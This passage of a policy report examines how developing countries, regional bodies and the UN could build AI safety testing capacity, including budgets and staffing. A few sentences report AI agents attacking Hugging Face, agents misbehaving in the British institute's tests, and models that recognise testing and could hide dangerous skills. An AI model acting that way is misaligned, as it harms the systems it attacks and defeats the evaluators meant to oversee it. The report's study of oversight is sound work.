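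Supporters of local institutes usually want a broad definition of safety. In EdexLive's *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment*, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called India's focus on local risks distinctive and mentioned national security, deepfakes of women, dangers to children and threats to the elderly. Thigo also wants to include disinformation and AI's water use.

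A team of twenty could spend all its time on such a list and never reach the rarest and worst dangers. India's record gives this worry some support, as none of the first eight themes or the five later projects deals directly with biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Before the summit, Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* made the same complaint, arguing that the meetings had lost the focus on safety they had at Bletchley Park and that New Delhi was unlikely to restore it.

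Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras and led the summit working group behind the Commons, defends the broader approach in a Carnegie Endowment podcast. He says that more than 60% of the summit's events and discussions were about safety, trust or cooperation across borders. He thinks existential risk was the wrong place to start in a region where AI could improve health care and education for hundreds of millions of people. This is convincing as advice on winning political support. But the 60% covers a very wide category, and choosing a better starting point does not settle who will test for severe risks.

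Severe risks concern poorer countries too, as Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Indian officials have begun to make similar points. Shrivastava called for guardrails in October, citing Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The next day S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said that times had changed since the World Bank produced its new report on AI and that existential risks had become far more explicit, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. Officials therefore noticed severe risks despite a broad definition, although India still lacked a team to test for them.

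Copying a narrow British remit would also have drawbacks. The Centre for Communication Governance, at a law university in Delhi, warns in *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* that a shift elsewhere from safety towards innovation could hurt countries where bias and low digital literacy persist.

For most small countries, the sensible compromise is to test local services themselves and rely on stronger institutes for severe risks, even though those institutes may withhold their most serious findings. A country as large as India could try to do both. In Business Standard's *AI safety frameworks must keep pace with rapid advances in LLM tools*, two founders of the advocacy group AISC suggest that India could become a testing centre for frontier models, much as it became a major producer of generic medicines. But India would first need the benchmarks that Vatsa found missing.

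### Promoting AI and judging it

The IndiaAI Mission exists mainly to develop Indian AI, and well over half its budget is for computing power and models. In November 2026 the ministry presented three models that the Mission had supported, which the Financial Express describes as suitable for secure systems with no internet connection. If one of them proved unsafe, the institute would have to report that its own parent had funded it. The ministry also plans to list approved models for government offices, so the same people could end up funding, testing and recommending a model.

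In September, sources in India's ministry said they saw no reason to slow the country's AI push, although they were concerned about safety, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). The conflict may be even sharper in Malaysia, because AI Malaysia has to make the national plan work and a bad test result could delay one of the plan's own projects.

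Officials answer that safety and promotion have the same goal. Abhishek Singh, who then ran the IndiaAI Mission, said at the February launch that the main aim was for more people to benefit from AI, and that limiting harm was part of doing this responsibly. The British and American institutes also belong to ministries that promote technology or business, yet the British one has published findings that embarrassed it, including the misbehaviour of agents in its own tests. Independence would be harder for India's institute, because it would also have to examine models that its own ministry had sponsored, while the British institute mostly examines models from private companies, many of them American.

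A government could adopt some fairly simple protections, such as requiring the institute to publish its results, giving the director a fixed term and putting outsiders on its board. The Centre for Communication Governance recommends involving several kinds of stakeholder in running an institute. Under the Indian notice of May 2026, the director would have a contract post and would take risks and problems to the "competent authority" (the responsible officials). The notice did not mention publication.

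Chaudhuri wants the institute to have the same standing as India's Atomic Energy Commission or its space agency, and to be run by a leading scientist. This would make the institute harder to ignore. But India created both organisations to build technology, so they are poor models for a body whose job is to find faults in technology.

### Using an existing agency instead

It is reasonable for the Indian sceptics to ask whether an institute would be yet another bureaucracy, because existing agencies already have relevant skills and resources. A cybersecurity agency has secure computers and staff who deal with attacks. A medicines regulator knows how to judge evidence about patients and may be able to keep a dangerous product off the market. Germany has built its new institute on two existing agencies. In India, Mint's *AI governance* reports that the ministry set up an inter-ministerial group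 on AI and a committee of technical experts in April 2026. The institute will have to work out its role alongside them.

An existing agency tends to notice only the part of the problem it knows. Security staff might find nothing wrong with the Malawian chatbot, because nobody has attacked it. The health regulator would understand the danger but might have nobody who can run and score thousands of test conversations. If the regulators for health, banking and farming each hired such people, they would compete for the same few candidates. One central team could work for all of them. Developers may also be more open with a team that has no power to punish them.

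Without that power, testers can show that a product is dangerous but must rely on somebody else to act on the finding. Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, told the February meeting that companies will neglect safety as long as being unsafe carries no penalty. India's government said on 8 October that the time for AI regulation had come and promised a consultation paper within a month. In December the ministry attributed the paper's delay to developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

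A small country could start with a few testers inside an agency that already has legal powers, then move them into a separate institute if the work grows. The testers would need permission to work for every ministry, or no one would be responsible for testing some systems, such as a health chatbot. India has a better case for a separate institute because it has 22 official languages, a large market and several regulators that could use the results.

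## The case for regional institutes shared by several countries

A small country that cannot staff a testing laboratory alone could share one with its neighbours. Suppose ten governments can each pay for three testers. Ten separate teams of three would struggle to keep up with new models, but one team of thirty would be larger than the American institute was in 2024, when Araujo and colleagues put its staff at around a dozen. The shared team would also need only one director, one set of secure computers and one agreement with each developer.

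Neighbouring countries often need the same tests, too. People speak Fula in Sierra Leone, Guinea, Senegal and many other African countries, so health ministries there could share one set of test questions about danger signs in pregnancy, with midwives in each country checking the local wording. The savings would be smaller in Southeast Asia, where most countries have their own national language. A joint institute there could still share computers, software and methods, but it would need speakers of Thai, Khmer, Burmese and many other languages.

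Supporters also expect countries to bargain better with AI developers as a region than alone. A developer might ignore a complaint from Sierra Leone about a chatbot's advice in Krio, but would have more reason to answer a body that advises dozens of governments on what to buy.

### A proposed institute for Africa

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes one institute for the whole continent. To show the need, it first cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries. Only 11 of the 41 African states surveyed showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Only Kenya combined government policies, government action and work outside government.

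The figure is probably higher than 11 by now, because the survey collected its data between November 2021 and November 2023. Britain and the United States announced the first institutes in that last month, and South Africa's draft AI policy, which has a section on safety and security, came out the following year.

The shortage of computing power is a stronger argument for sharing. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, which makes it hard for African groups to run large automated tests on frontier models.

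The proposed institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and help governments and regulators manage them. It could set up local teams for particular problems, such as AI-generated disinformation, and represent African priorities in international discussions. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Segun and colleagues also want tests in more than 25 African languages and an early warning system that could spot deepfakes or inflammatory stories in languages such as Swahili and Oromo. They cite the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, where deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict.

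The proposal does not specify a host country, budget or staff size. It also does not specify whether the institute would belong to the African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states, to a university, or to a smaller group of governments.

A separate annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years, would negotiate with technology companies for fair terms and better safeguards for African users. This would work only if governments negotiated jointly, and a government that receives a large offer has a reason to make its own deal. In 2024, for example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya alone.

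The AU has taken some steps in this direction. Its 2024 continental AI strategy calls for technical safety standards, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and a group of experts on how AI affects peace and security. The AU had appointed the experts by the time Segun and colleagues wrote. These steps do not create an institute, and the strategy relies on member states to turn it into law.

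The University of Cape Town already leads something similar on a smaller scale, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. Jonathan Shock, a researcher there, helped write the proposal for a continental institute. A development programme funds the hub, so it could begin work without a treaty or a contest between governments to host it. But no government has agreed to act on the hub's findings, and it has no mandate to speak for the continent.

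### Southeast Asia's network

Governments in Southeast Asia have gone further than African ones, but they have agreed on a network rather than a joint laboratory. The 11-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a declaration establishing its AI Safety Network at a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Two months earlier, in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's secretary-general had called it the first AI safety network endorsed by a whole region and looked forward to its formal establishment by early 2026 (Kao, 2025).

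According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, participation in the network is voluntary and its work will not bind members. The network will share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards, and ASEAN's declaration includes universities, companies and civil society in this work. ASEAN's leaders left the working arrangements and long-term funding to their ministers and asked Malaysia to draft a proposal.

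The digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). But in the joint statement from their Hanoi meeting (ASEAN, 2026), they still described putting the network into operation as a future commitment. The long economic section of the leaders' May summit statement (ASEAN, 2026) covers digital policy and AI but does not mention the network. In that section, the leaders welcomed ASEAN's first shared high-performance computer, which is open to every member. At 4.2 petaflops, it is far less powerful than an AI company's data centre, but a joint team could use it to test smaller open models.

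Other governments are also interested in working with the region. At a meeting between China and ASEAN in September, Vietnam proposed that researchers and companies on both sides share ways of assessing risk, and said that testing should reflect local languages and cultures, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026). In November, Australia's prime minister announced a digital package for ASEAN that includes developing AI safety standards. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) found little detail about funding in the announcement.

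A regional body could accept help from several outside partners without depending on any one of them. But its members might align with different partners and then disagree about whose models need the closest examination.

Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, and its plans include shared AI tools and easier movement of data across borders (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). These plans could help a joint testing team, but their main aim is to get more businesses to use AI.

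Latin America would gain more from a shared institute than Southeast Asia would, because tests in Spanish and Portuguese would be useful in most of the region. Its governments agreed in Santiago in October 2023 to work towards an intergovernmental council on AI, but the council would coordinate policy rather than test AI systems. Technical cooperation has so far gone mainly into building AI. For example, Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, an open language model developed with partners across the region.

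The Caribbean has a useful model in public health. Its governments signed an agreement in 2011 to merge five regional health bodies into the Caribbean Public Health Agency, which began work in 2013. The agency had existing staff and laboratories to build on, which a new AI institute would lack.

### The European Union's common law and budget

The EU's AI Office is already shared by 27 states. Araujo and colleagues write that in 2021 the EU began designing a body to govern AI, and that it launched the office in early 2024 with €46.5 million in set-up funding and a unit for AI safety. The set-up funding comes to about €1.7 million per member state.

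Other regions would find the EU's AI Office hard to copy. The office did not need its own treaty or a new funding system because it is part of the European Commission, which already had permanent staff and a budget that every member state pays into. The Commission can also propose laws that apply across the EU. One of these, the AI Act, gives the office legal power to examine models, and a developer that refuses risks its business across the EU market.

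An African institute would have no such law to rely on. It could use some national laws, since Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. But if it found that a chatbot leaked patients' records, it would have to persuade each country's regulator to act, and some countries would not have one.

Even in the EU, France and Germany have their own institutes alongside the shared body. National institutes are also emerging in Southeast Asia. Singapore's institute already tests whether safeguards work in languages other than English, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*, and Malaysia is building an institute. A shared laboratory would therefore matter most to members such as Laos and Cambodia, which can contribute the least to it.

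### Lessons from the African Medicines Agency

The African Union (AU) has tried to build a shared technical regulator before. The African Medicines Agency took more than six years to go from an adopted treaty to a first director-general, twice as long as AI safety institutes have existed. The AU's assembly adopted the treaty in February 2019. It needed 15 ratifications and came into force in November 2021. The AU chose Rwanda as the host in July 2022, after several countries had offered, and the agency got its first director-general, Delese Mimi Darko of Ghana, in June 2025.

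The case for the African Medicines Agency was much like the case for an African AI institute. Many African countries cannot assess complicated medicines alone, and a shared body can organise reviews for all of them. But countries with stronger regulators had less to gain. By 2024 neither Nigeria nor South Africa, two of the continent's largest medicines markets, had ratified the treaty. An AI institute could also struggle to get the countries whose researchers and money it would need most to join.

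Much of the agency's early support came from outside Africa. In February 2022 the European Commission, the EU's medicines agency, Belgium, France, Germany and the Gates Foundation promised more than €100 million over five years for the agency and related work on medicines regulation in Africa.

An AI institute might move faster than a medicines regulator. A regulator influences which products companies may sell, so governments had good reason to define the agency's powers in a treaty. An institute that only tests and advises could start with an agreement between a few ministries, or inside a university as the Cape Town hub did, and seek a treaty later if it needed legal powers. Without a treaty, governments and companies could ignore its advice.

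### Hosts, contributions and secrets

A dispute over which country will host a regional body can delay its opening. ASEAN announced a centre for public health emergencies in 2020. Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam all wanted to host it, and in 2022 health ministers decided to divide it among the three. In May 2026 ASEAN's leaders were still looking forward to its establishment.

Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network and offered to host a permanent secretariat, which seems to have avoided a contest over where to put it. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* describes the plan. This arrangement makes the network depend heavily on one government's continued interest. An African institute could reduce both problems by putting a small office in one country and testing teams in several others, though it would lose some of the benefit of having its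 experts in one place.

Sharing the costs of a regional institute is harder when some members are much richer than others. ASEAN's members pay equal shares of its secretariat's budget, so Laos pays as much as Singapore, and the budget is limited by what the poorest members will accept. If ASEAN's AI safety network did the same, it could probably afford meetings and training but not a laboratory. Payments based on national income would raise more, but the largest contributors would expect more say over which models and languages it tested first. As a compromise, richer members could lend staff and equipment while every member keeps an equal vote on the yearly plan.

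ASEAN also decides by consensus, which suits declarations better than testing. A developer may release a new model every few months, and an institute that needed 11 governments to approve each test would usually finish too late. Members could avoid this by agreeing on priorities once a year and letting the director choose the models and methods. They would have to accept that some results might embarrass them. Segun and colleagues describe fears that African governments will use facial recognition against their opponents, and those governments might not want an institute they fund to examine such systems.

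Governments may be even more reluctant to share security findings. Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border in 2025, and each would be reluctant to tell the other that a model can break into its own power grid. A regional body's premises can also be insecure. Segun and colleagues mention a 2020 report that accused China of spying on the AU's headquarters through the building's cameras, which China denied.

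Southeast Asia's experience with cybersecurity gives some reason to hope that countries would share information through a regional AI institute. ASEAN launched a regional computer emergency response team in October 2024, and by May 2025 all its members had joined the team's platform for sharing information about threats and attacks. Their membership does not prove that they share their most sensitive findings there. An AI institute could start by sharing less sensitive results, such as failures in health advice or weak safeguards in local languages, and give details of a security flaw only to the country at risk and the developer that can fix it.

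## The case for working through the United Nations

Regional institutes would still leave out any country whose neighbours had not set one up. The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states, so it could bring in nearly every country at once. People who want it to lead argue that AI affects all of these countries, that no other organisation includes so many of them, and that governments will not feel bound by rules a small group wrote without them.

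Consent matters because test results protect nobody until someone acts on them. If the British institute published a standard for testing health chatbots, Sierra Leone's health ministry could write it into its contracts, and would probably be more willing to do so if its own officials had helped draft it. Small countries often adopt foreign rules they had no part in writing, but usually because they want to sell goods in the market those rules govern. Sierra Leone mostly buys AI products, so it has less reason to adopt such rules for AI. The drawback of wide consent is that a standard 193 governments can all accept may require very little of developers.

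### Supporters and their motives

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has repeatedly argued for working through the UN. In Shanghai in July 2026 he said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). Earlier that month he argued that when countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, "safety travels with the technology", whereas a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs and protects no one (Global Issues, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026). The UN's reputation is also at stake. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, hoped that the UN's work on AI would show it was not "lost in the past or too slow to act" (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026).

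Many developing countries want practical help as well as a say in the rules. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first large meeting on AI governance. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found that universal access to AI was the recurring theme most likely to produce commitments. A UN process that follows its members' wishes might therefore deliver more computers and training than safety tests.

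China supports the UN partly as a counterweight to the United States. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, Fu also attacked powers that form cliques and press other countries to use their technology instead of China's. So China also has a commercial motive, because standards that developing countries help to write are less likely to shut out Chinese models.

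Some rich countries and AI companies want international rules for other reasons. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued that safeguards need international cooperation because AI's risks cross borders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both asked for common standards. These would also bind their competitors, so the companies have a reason beyond public safety to want them.

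### The Scientific Panel

In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give governments a shared account of the evidence. An open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, and an independent review narrowed them to 40, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The members do not represent their governments or employers. Guterres announced their appointment in a February 2026 speech in New Delhi, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*.

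The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The 40 members come from 37 countries. Eight members are from Africa, and China, Germany and the United States have two each. One member, Balaraman Ravindran, led the working group behind India's Trusted AI Commons.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report about a week before governments met in Geneva in July. Much of it bears directly on who can test AI:

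- AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.
- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and could hide a dangerous skill.
- Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Most UN members depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit.
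- The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%.
- Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and their safeguards may not fit local habits.

The last finding supports Sierra Leone's worry about a chatbot that speaks Krio, although it does not show how any particular chatbot would behave. The Panel also wrote that building national and regional AI safety institutes "may help" countries develop the capacity to govern AI, and that lending technical staff to regulators could help too. The wording is cautious because the Panel's mandate is to inform policy, not prescribe it. Still, the UN's own scientists treated institutes as part of the solution and did not propose the Panel as a substitute for them.

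Governments can get a similar review of the evidence outside the UN from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio also chairs. The British institute provides its secretariat. The UN Panel's main advantage is its standing. A government that suspects Britain of favouring itself or its allies may more readily accept a report from UN-appointed scientists from 37 countries.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

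The same General Assembly resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative interprets the choice of two small countries as an attempt to shift attention away from the Western states that usually dominate such meetings.

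CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, while EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. On either count, more than 20 UN members did not attend, but the meeting was still far larger than any gathering of the Network.

Six months earlier, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements. The meeting did produce a written result, an 18-page summary that the co-chairs released on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging:

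- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Closing the gaps in computing power, data and skills will take sustained investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

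None of these points is about how to test frontier models or who should do it. The summary is also not binding, because it is the co-chairs' account of the discussion rather than an agreement that governments negotiated.

The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij writes that the co-chairs should work towards common understandings on priorities. In de Mooij's view, the wide membership that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement harder.

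### The capacity-building network

Guterres has also promoted a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which would link training and research centres to help developing countries. It is separate from the institutes' Network. Governments nominate the centres, and by July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had done so. Guterres also wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power.

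For Sierra Leone, the capacity-building network could be more useful than a seat in Geneva. An engineer from the health ministry might spend six months at a centre abroad, learn to run an evaluation and come home able to test the Krio chatbot. But a government may nominate a centre that specialises in building AI for farms or schools and has nobody who can teach red teaming. The choice of centre could also affect which country's methods and models the engineer learns to use, so a ministry would do well to send people to more than one centre.

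### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded an organisation outside the UN. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping describing WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South.

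WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) confirms the ratification, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) adds that WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. In *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two.

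Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists all of the first 29 signatories. The site is an unusual source for treaty news, but its list matches the members that Xinhua and Brasil de Fato name. Ten signatories are African, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa, while the institutes' Network has only one African member. Indonesia, Malaysia and three other Southeast Asian states also signed.

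According to EconoTimes, China says that WAICO will focus on practical partnerships and capacity-building in the Global South, which is close to the top priority in governments' submissions to the UN. That helps explain its quick growth. Safe and fair AI is also a goal in its founding agreement, but this does not necessarily mean that WAICO will test models. If it does test them, members without their own testers will have to trust its findings on Chinese models, much as others have to trust the American institute.

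### The September 2026 statement

In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement that proposed a stronger role for the UN. It followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July and similar incidents involving models from Anthropic and Meta. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces, has three requests:

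- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation".
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

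The Finnish version of 21 September lists 20 countries and the European Commission as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries in the version the Dutch government released the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

The second request could fit any of the approaches to extending AI safety institutes, since a country might get "trusted evaluation" from its own institute, a regional one or a foreign one that shares its results. The signatories did not choose between these, which probably made the text easier to sign. They also called for mandatory testing without specifying which law would require it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

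The table compares three groupings. The WAICO column covers only the first 29 signatories.

| Country | Signed the September statement | Signed WAICO agreement in July | Member of the institutes' Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No | No |
| China | No | Yes | No |
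| Russia | No | Yes | No |
| Malaysia | No | Yes | No |
| Britain | No | No | Yes |
| France | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| India | No | No | No |

Kenya is the only country in all three. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan joined China's organisation and also asked for independent tests of frontier models, so they evidently saw no contradiction between the two. A country with little bargaining power has good reason to keep several options open.

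Guterres welcomed the statement immediately. At the General Assembly the next day, he proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). President Donald Trump told the same meeting that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The Security Council debated the issue on 23 September. France, which chaired the debate, had not signed the statement but urged countries to write common rules within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). France and its partners followed with the Paris Call in November, and Britain hopes to broker an agreement through the G20 in 2027. International oversight has gained supporters since September, but they are pursuing it through several forums, and the UN institution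 remains a proposal.

### American resistance and other obstacles

One worry is that the UN moves too slowly. In 2024, governments agreed on the mandate for its work, and the first Dialogue met about two years later. Britain turned a new taskforce into a working institute in seven months. An annual meeting is also far too infrequent for judging individual models.

The Panel has moved faster than the diplomats. It published its preliminary report within five months of its appointment and had issued a first thematic brief by 21 September, according to El Balad's *إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدمة* (2026). The UN can evidently work quickly when it asks scientists for evidence and doesn't need every government to approve the text. This is more encouraging for shared reports than for binding rules.

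American opposition is harder to overcome, because most leading developers are American. *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (News, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". The United States had already shown in September that it could interrupt even the British institute's access to new models, and a UN inspector would be less likely to get access. Washington could also discuss the risks with Beijing outside the UN. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials were considering a direct channel for raising AI concerns.

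But Kratsios also urged other governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share best practice. UN training centres and shared test methods would fit that advice quite well, regardless of Washington's view of the UN. American resistance is therefore a strong objection to a UN body that inspects frontier models, but a weak one to a UN programme that teaches people to test health chatbots.

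Some governments may also dislike scrutiny of their own conduct. At the Security Council, Russia insisted that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that international talks should proceed by consensus. Under a strict consensus rule, any government could block a study it disliked. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the Geneva statement of the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. This is only weak evidence of hostility, because Japan's statement did not mention human rights either.

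The Panel's members include scientists from China, Iran and Russia, yet its report has a section on human rights and warns that the concentration of AI could enable "authoritarian capture". The members could write this because they do not speak for their governments. It would be harder for an institution that depended on governments for each decision to write such a report.

### Could the UN do the testing itself?

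The Panel only assesses existing evidence and the Dialogue is a yearly meeting, so neither could replace an AI safety institute. Without national institutes, the Panel would lose one of its few sources of evidence outside the AI companies. Guterres has acknowledged this dependence by inviting experts from safety institutes and frontier laboratories to contribute to the Panel's work.

The institution that the September signatories want UN members to explore could in principle employ its own testers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which works closely with the UN, has laboratories and sends inspectors to nuclear sites. But the United States and the Soviet Union both supported its creation, and states sign agreements to let its inspectors in. An AI agency would need similar agreements from the countries where developers train their models. Amodei asked the Security Council for evaluation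 and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Company support would help, but companies could not promise access if their own government forbade it.

The World Health Organization's work on influenza is a more realistic model. National laboratories in more than 100 countries collect samples and send some to a few specialist centres for detailed study. The organisation then uses the results to recommend which strains vaccines should cover. In a similar system for AI, local testers would report failures such as bad advice in Krio, the strongest institutes would study the most dangerous capabilities, and a UN body would agree on common definitions and circulate the findings.

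Incident reports would be a good place to start, because they require no access to unreleased models. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. Altman wanted secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other about new weaknesses. With both in place, Freetown's power company could learn that an AI agent had broken into a similar company elsewhere and check its own computers. The warnings would still have to leave out sensitive details.

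The Panel could also help countries without testers take less on trust. If the British or Chinese institutes published a reassuring result, the Panel's scientists, who come from 37 countries, could check whether the method supported the conclusion and tell every government what they found. They would still see only what the institute chose to publish, unless governments also gave them access to the confidential results.

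## What a small institute needs: staff, computing power and money

A local testing team has to repeat its tests as products change, so it costs money every year, whether it works for a ministry, a regional institute or a UN reporting system. Annual government spending on existing institutes ranges from about $5 million in Australia to nearly $90 million in Britain. Most poorer countries could not match Britain's spending, so they need to know how much useful testing a smaller budget can buy.

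### What existing institutes spend

Britain's AI Security Institute gives its funding on its website as £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year. A New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in spring 2026 reported £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing, which is a total for several years. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that the government promised the institute an extra £120 million in October, but gives no period for it. Spread over four years, the money would raise the yearly budget by almost half.

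Staff figures for the British institute also vary. The Indian Express gives roughly 100 employees, while *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, gives more than 250. The lower figure may cover only technical staff, since the annual report of the institute's parent department, DSIT (2026), mentions just over 100 of them, and the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. If Bitkom's total is right, the institute spends about $350,000 a year per employee, far more than it pays most of them, because the budget also covers things like equipment and research grants.

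The American center has much less. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it can also spend half of a two-year government loan of $10 million. Transformer therefore puts Britain's funding at almost six times the American center's, while the Associated Press, counting only the $10 million, puts it at about eight times. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the center needs closer to $100 million.

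The table converts pounds at the October 2026 rate and euros at about $1.16, and rounds to the nearest million dollars.

| Country | Funding | US dollars a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m a year, plus £120m over an unknown period | $88m before the extra money | Over 100 technical; perhaps 250 in all |
| Germany (proposals only) | €60m to €75m a year | $70m to $87m | Undecided |
| United States | $10m a year, plus half of a $10m loan | $15m | Less than a third of Britain's |
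| Canada | C$50m over five years | $7m | Unclear |
| Australia | A$29.9m over four years | $5m | Unclear |
| Singapore | S$50m for the whole host centre, announced in 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Korea | Unclear | Unclear | About 30 planned at the 2024 launch |
| Japan | Unclear | Unclear | Roughly 20 to 30 in 2024 |
| India | A possible first ₹20 crore | $2m in total | Still hiring its leaders in 2026 |

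Canada and Australia are probably better guides for a poorer country than Britain is. Both are rich but have chosen to spend less than a tenth of what Britain spends.

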